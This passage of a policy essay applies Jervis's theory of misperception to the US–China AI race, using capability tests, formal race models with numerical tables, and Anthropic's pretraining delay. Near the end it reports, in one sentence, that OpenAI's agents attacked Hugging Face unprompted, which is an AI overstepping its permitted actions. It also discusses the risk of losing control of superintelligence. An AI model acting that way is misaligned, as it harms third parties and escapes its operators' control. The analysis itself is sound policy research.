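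Her evidence came mostly from business. Companies had passed off human workers as scheduling chatbots and transcription software. Developers of driverless cars had spent more than $100 billion, and none had managed sustained driving without a safety driver. That last example is now out of date, because Waymo runs paid rides in several cities with nobody at the wheel.

Cummings's reasoning about incentives still holds after this example, but she also assumed that impressive claims about AI were probably hollow. An analyst who applied that assumption to driverless cars would have been right in 2020 and badly wrong by 2026. It has also become harder to keep feigning strength with any model the public can use. DeepSeek did a mild version of this by choosing flattering benchmarks, and CAISI published its correction within weeks. Bluffing should work better for military systems and unreleased models,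 as should hiding strength, which Cummings did not discuss.

### Testing a rival's models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, and private organisations can do the same. American analysts could not order Soviet missiles to test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a later version, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Other researchers can rerun such tests, which matters because CAISI is not neutral. Its parent agency, NIST, says that CAISI's work supports American leadership in AI.

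Americans can inspect the weights of leading Chinese models, while Chinese researchers can at best pay to use American ones. Neither side can test models the other has not released. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, but RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that the ranking left out Mythos. A Chinese official who relied on public rankings would have underestimated the gap between Chinese and American models.

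Estimates also go out of date quickly. CAISI published its finding on V4 Pro on 1 May. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot released K3 a month later, so within eleven weeks V4 Pro was no longer the model to measure.

Frequent small releases look like the conditions for Hypothesis 3, under which people explain away contrary evidence that arrives in pieces. In November 2025, for example, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but said it still trailed the American leaders. It said much the same of V4 Pro the following May. Someone who read each verdict alone might conclude that nothing was changing, even as UK AISI's figures showed the gap in hacking narrowing.

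Public commentators, by contrast, seem if anything to update too much on each release. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as K3 until early 2027. After its release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned on the day of the release that early benchmarks might overstate how well K3 did real work, and a week later the two institutes found it well behind the best American models at hacking. By late November, the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Officials may update more slowly, but there is little public evidence of how their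 beliefs have changed.

### Whether Jervis's cases were any different

One could object that none of this is new. Jervis held that only war can determine the true military balance, and that states' intentions may stay uncertain even after historians have read all the records. Before the Second World War, governments could count tanks and bombers, but this did not prevent errors about what the technology could do. Few people expected the blitzkrieg to bring France down, and strategic bombing proved far less powerful than many had predicted.

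The objection is mostly right. Even the missile gap could be settled only because it was a question of how many launchers there were, and nobody learned who would have won a nuclear war. AI capability is harder to measure because it has no obvious unit to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, but a rival can test much of it in peacetime, which makes it easier. The theory can therefore still apply, but anyone who accuses a government of misperceiving AI capability should say which ability they mean and what test would settle it.

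### Deciding in advance what would count

Jervis suggested several safeguards against misperception that suit AI well. He advised leaders to be suspicious when beliefs with no logical connection all support the same policy. In Finland in 1939, those who thought a Soviet base would be a disaster also tended to think that Moscow would back down if refused. Someone who believes that China is close behind, that losing the race would be catastrophic and that safety testing achieves little should be wary too, because each belief could be true without the others. Jervis also warned against letting organisations tie their identity to one image of the rival, and he recommended devil's advocates, preferably people who believed the unpopular view and had a stake in it.

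Jervis's most useful advice here is to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against one's beliefs. An official who thought in May 2026 that China was eight months behind could have written down that a Chinese score near 78 percent on PortBench before the autumn would prove the estimate wrong. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent that summer, slightly below V4 Pro. This result would have supported the estimate at a time when other headlines reported that the gap was closing. Jervis admitted that stating such expectations takes a lot of knowledge, and an official with only public scores would struggle to do this for unreleased models.

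Outside assessors can help with those models. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, have tested some American models before release. CAISI tested a preview version of Mythos that was not available to the public, with some of its safeguards switched off. It scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, against 41 for GPT-5.5. Assessors with this kind of access could correct some false beliefs about what American companies have built but not released. Officials in Beijing would still have to decide whether to trust an American government body, or testers who depend on the developers for access. These tests also don't give Washington any information from inside Chinese developers.

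## Which errors change safety decisions

Better testing can correct false beliefs about AI, but correcting a belief doesn't always change what people do. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis looked for misperceptions whose correction would have led to peace. The appeasers misread Hitler completely, but Jervis thought that if Britain and France had understood him, they would still have fought, only earlier and with better odds. Neither side would have made the concessions that peace required.

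Jervis applied the same test to errors about technology. In 1914 governments underrated the power of defence, but he doubted that a correct view would have stopped the July crisis, partly because Germany also believed that time was against it. Before the Second World War many overrated the power of strategic bombing, but he didn't say what a correct view would have changed. He warned that such questions are hypothetical and have no conclusive answers.

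In AI, an error changes a safety decision if a developer or government would have trained a model later, tested it longer or held it back had it known the truth. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein as writing that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". His decision depended on an error about the rival, but most of the scientists at Los Alamos stayed on after they learned the truth.

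### The race model

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of a race to develop a dangerous technology. Their players are two states, but the mathematics works equally well for two companies. Each player has a capability x, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a player down, so its performance is k = x − s. Player 1 wins with probability

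e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is decisiveness. When m is zero the race is a coin toss, and when m is very high the better performer always wins. The winner then puts the technology to use, and a disaster that harms both players follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

A player gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η stands for enmity. At η = 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth only 0.1, barely better than a disaster, so players will run large risks to avoid losing.

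In the model, players know neither capability, only their own, or both. The race is never riskier when they know neither than when each knows only its own. A player that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being behind and can't tell whether reducing safety would help it. When both capabilities are public, players compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Public knowledge is riskier than each player knowing only its own capability only when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capabilities can vary widely.

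Accurate information about a rival can therefore make a race more dangerous, which a theory of misperception might not predict. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries about the ambiguous period before AGI, mainly because of the risk of conflict between states. This need not contradict the model, in which uncertainty often makes players careful, because the model is mainly about accidents.

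### A worked example

The players in the model may lack information, but they don't hold systematically false beliefs. A simple example can add some. Its numbers are invented and don't come from Emery-Xu and colleagues, although its formula does. When decisiveness is extremely high and capabilities are public, the leader chooses

s = min(1, lead/η),

and the laggard chooses 1 − η times as much. Unless the lead is bigger than η, the gap between the two safety levels uses up the whole lead, so the leader can't be any safer without losing. The leader wins, and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. In the table, η is 0.9.

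| True lead | Mistake | Leader's s | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | None | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.45 | Both sides think the lead is 0.18 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.45 | Safety work is only 60% as effective as believed | 0.5 | 70% |
| 1.2 | None | 1 | 0% |
| 1.2 | Both sides think the lead is 0.93 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.2 | Safety work is only 60% as effective as believed | 1 | 40% |

The error about the rival does more harm than the error about the technology when the lead is smaller. With the larger lead, the error about the rival does no harm, because a lead of 0.93 is already enough for full safety, while the error about the technology raises the risk from 0 to 40 percent. This ranking depends on the numbers assumed. For example, if safety work were 90 percent as effective as believed, the error about the technology would raise the risk in the closer race only from 50 to 55 percent.

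The table shows how dangerous each error is, but Jervis's test is whether correcting the error would change a choice. Misjudging the lead as 0.18 passes, because the leader would otherwise have chosen 0.5. Misjudging the effectiveness of safety work fails, because if both players learned the truth, every payoff would shrink by 40 percent and each player would choose the same s as before. Learning the truth would change their choices only if they could decline to build the technology, or if a disaster were much worse than losing, and the model allows neither.

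Other errors about the technology change choices in the model. Decisiveness depends partly on the technology. If both sides wrongly believe that a tiny lead will settle the race when the outcome is mostly luck, correcting them moves s from 0.5 towards 1. Correcting a mistake about enmity can have a similar effect. If η were really 0.45, the leader with a lead of 0.45 would choose full safety. But η depends both on what a rival would do with powerful AI and on what the AI would enable it to do, so a mistake about η can be about the rival, the technology or both.

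Emery-Xu and colleagues see the effect of decisiveness in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a weapon ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily and eventually carried out the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but America had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have increased the urgency anyway.

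### Bias and honest disagreement

People misjudge AI in both directions. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many programmers were by then unwilling to do some tasks without AI. Newer tools may well have helped more, but that wouldn't explain why the original group misjudged its own experience.

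Forecasters have made the opposite error, underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average they gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists in the field gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. One result is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks in the tournament.

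Some disagreements about AI don't involve bias. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making them that small would take many years of slowing down. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

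Neither of them thinks the United States leads China by many years. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, and no measurement can yet settle that. It is too early to say that either misperceives the technology, but their beliefs about it affect what they want to do.

### When beliefs about the danger decide

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence, that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its developer lost control of it. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and such fast improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control. Rivals who foresaw the danger might also attack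 the project before it was finished.

The argument works only against people who accept its premise of a decisive advantage. A company that builds AI for revenue, or a government that expects gradual economic gains, can reject that premise and keep going.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. Correcting either belief could reverse the decision, and neither kind of error takes priority in the example. The United States should hold back if the true risk of losing control is 25 percent, or if the true chance of China building it is only 5 percent.

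*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can either race or pause. Pausing is perfectly safe, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Unlike in the earlier race model, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to a rival. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all).

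The model's formulas give the following thresholds for two exactly level states. The table shows decisiveness, which is the inverse of the model's measure of technological uncertainty.

| Decisiveness | W | Both race | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 5 | 1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
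| 10 | 0.7 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Two states will race if both think losing control of AI would do little harm, and stop if both think it would do enough harm, whatever either expects of the other. Between those thresholds, they face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to. A false belief about the rival can then keep both sides racing, as it could for Anthropic, which has said it is willing to pause if others do. In the top row, the trust dilemma covers a wide range of harm, so leaders could agree that AI is very dangerous and still race because they distrust each other.

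Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite public statements by researchers, opinion polls, the Biden administration's executive order and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure what today's leaders believe. Trump's revocation of the Biden order also shows that government action on the danger can be reversed.

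### When beliefs about the rival decide

A developer that fully understands the danger may still cut safety if it thinks a rival is close. In the moratorium model, suppose decisiveness is 5, the winner takes everything and C is 0.5. A state with a lead of 0.3 will pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. But if it wrongly thinks the two are level, it will race, even when both states are right about the technology.

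Developers keep going partly because they believe their competitors would be less careful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts rough numbers on Anthropic's reasoning. If AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 percent when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But if the competitors are just as careful, Anthropic no longer has this reason to stay in the race. Felstead suggests that every developer may think itself the most careful, which is a reason to doubt the 20-point difference.

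Competitive pressure doesn't require a mistake, though. In September 2026, a week after Amodei called for a slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese account of the same Reuters story, 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), cites Ramp data showing that Astra had about 13 percent of business spending on AI, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

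Anthropic therefore seems to have been right that OpenAI was gaining on it, and better information wouldn't have removed the pressure. The story also doesn't show that Anthropic cut corners, since the company was assessing the new model's safety while it considered the release.

### Anthropic's training delay

Two months later, by contrast, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary.

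Before the delay, Amodei had changed his mind mostly about the technology. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei, in his September essay, dismissed the 2023 call for a pause as premature because the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Neither reason depends on a rival being weaker or friendlier than he had thought, although the second involved a competitor's model.

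Amodei has said that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Taken at face value, this means that an error about the technology passes Jervis's test, at least if it is large enough. An executive's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but this one includes a commitment that others could hold him to.

Beliefs about rivals still affect how much delay Amodei will accept. He rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he also wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his position as saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If Amodei had thought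 that China was two weeks behind, he might have chosen a shorter delay or none. The wish to protect the weights also concerns rivals, who are among the likely thieves.

Concern about the technology gave Anthropic a reason to delay, and its view of its rivals probably limited how long it would delay. A six-week delay is too small a sacrifice to show which belief Anthropic would act on if the two conflicted. Lifland reports that his group's model estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company continues this practice, Lifland expects it to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.
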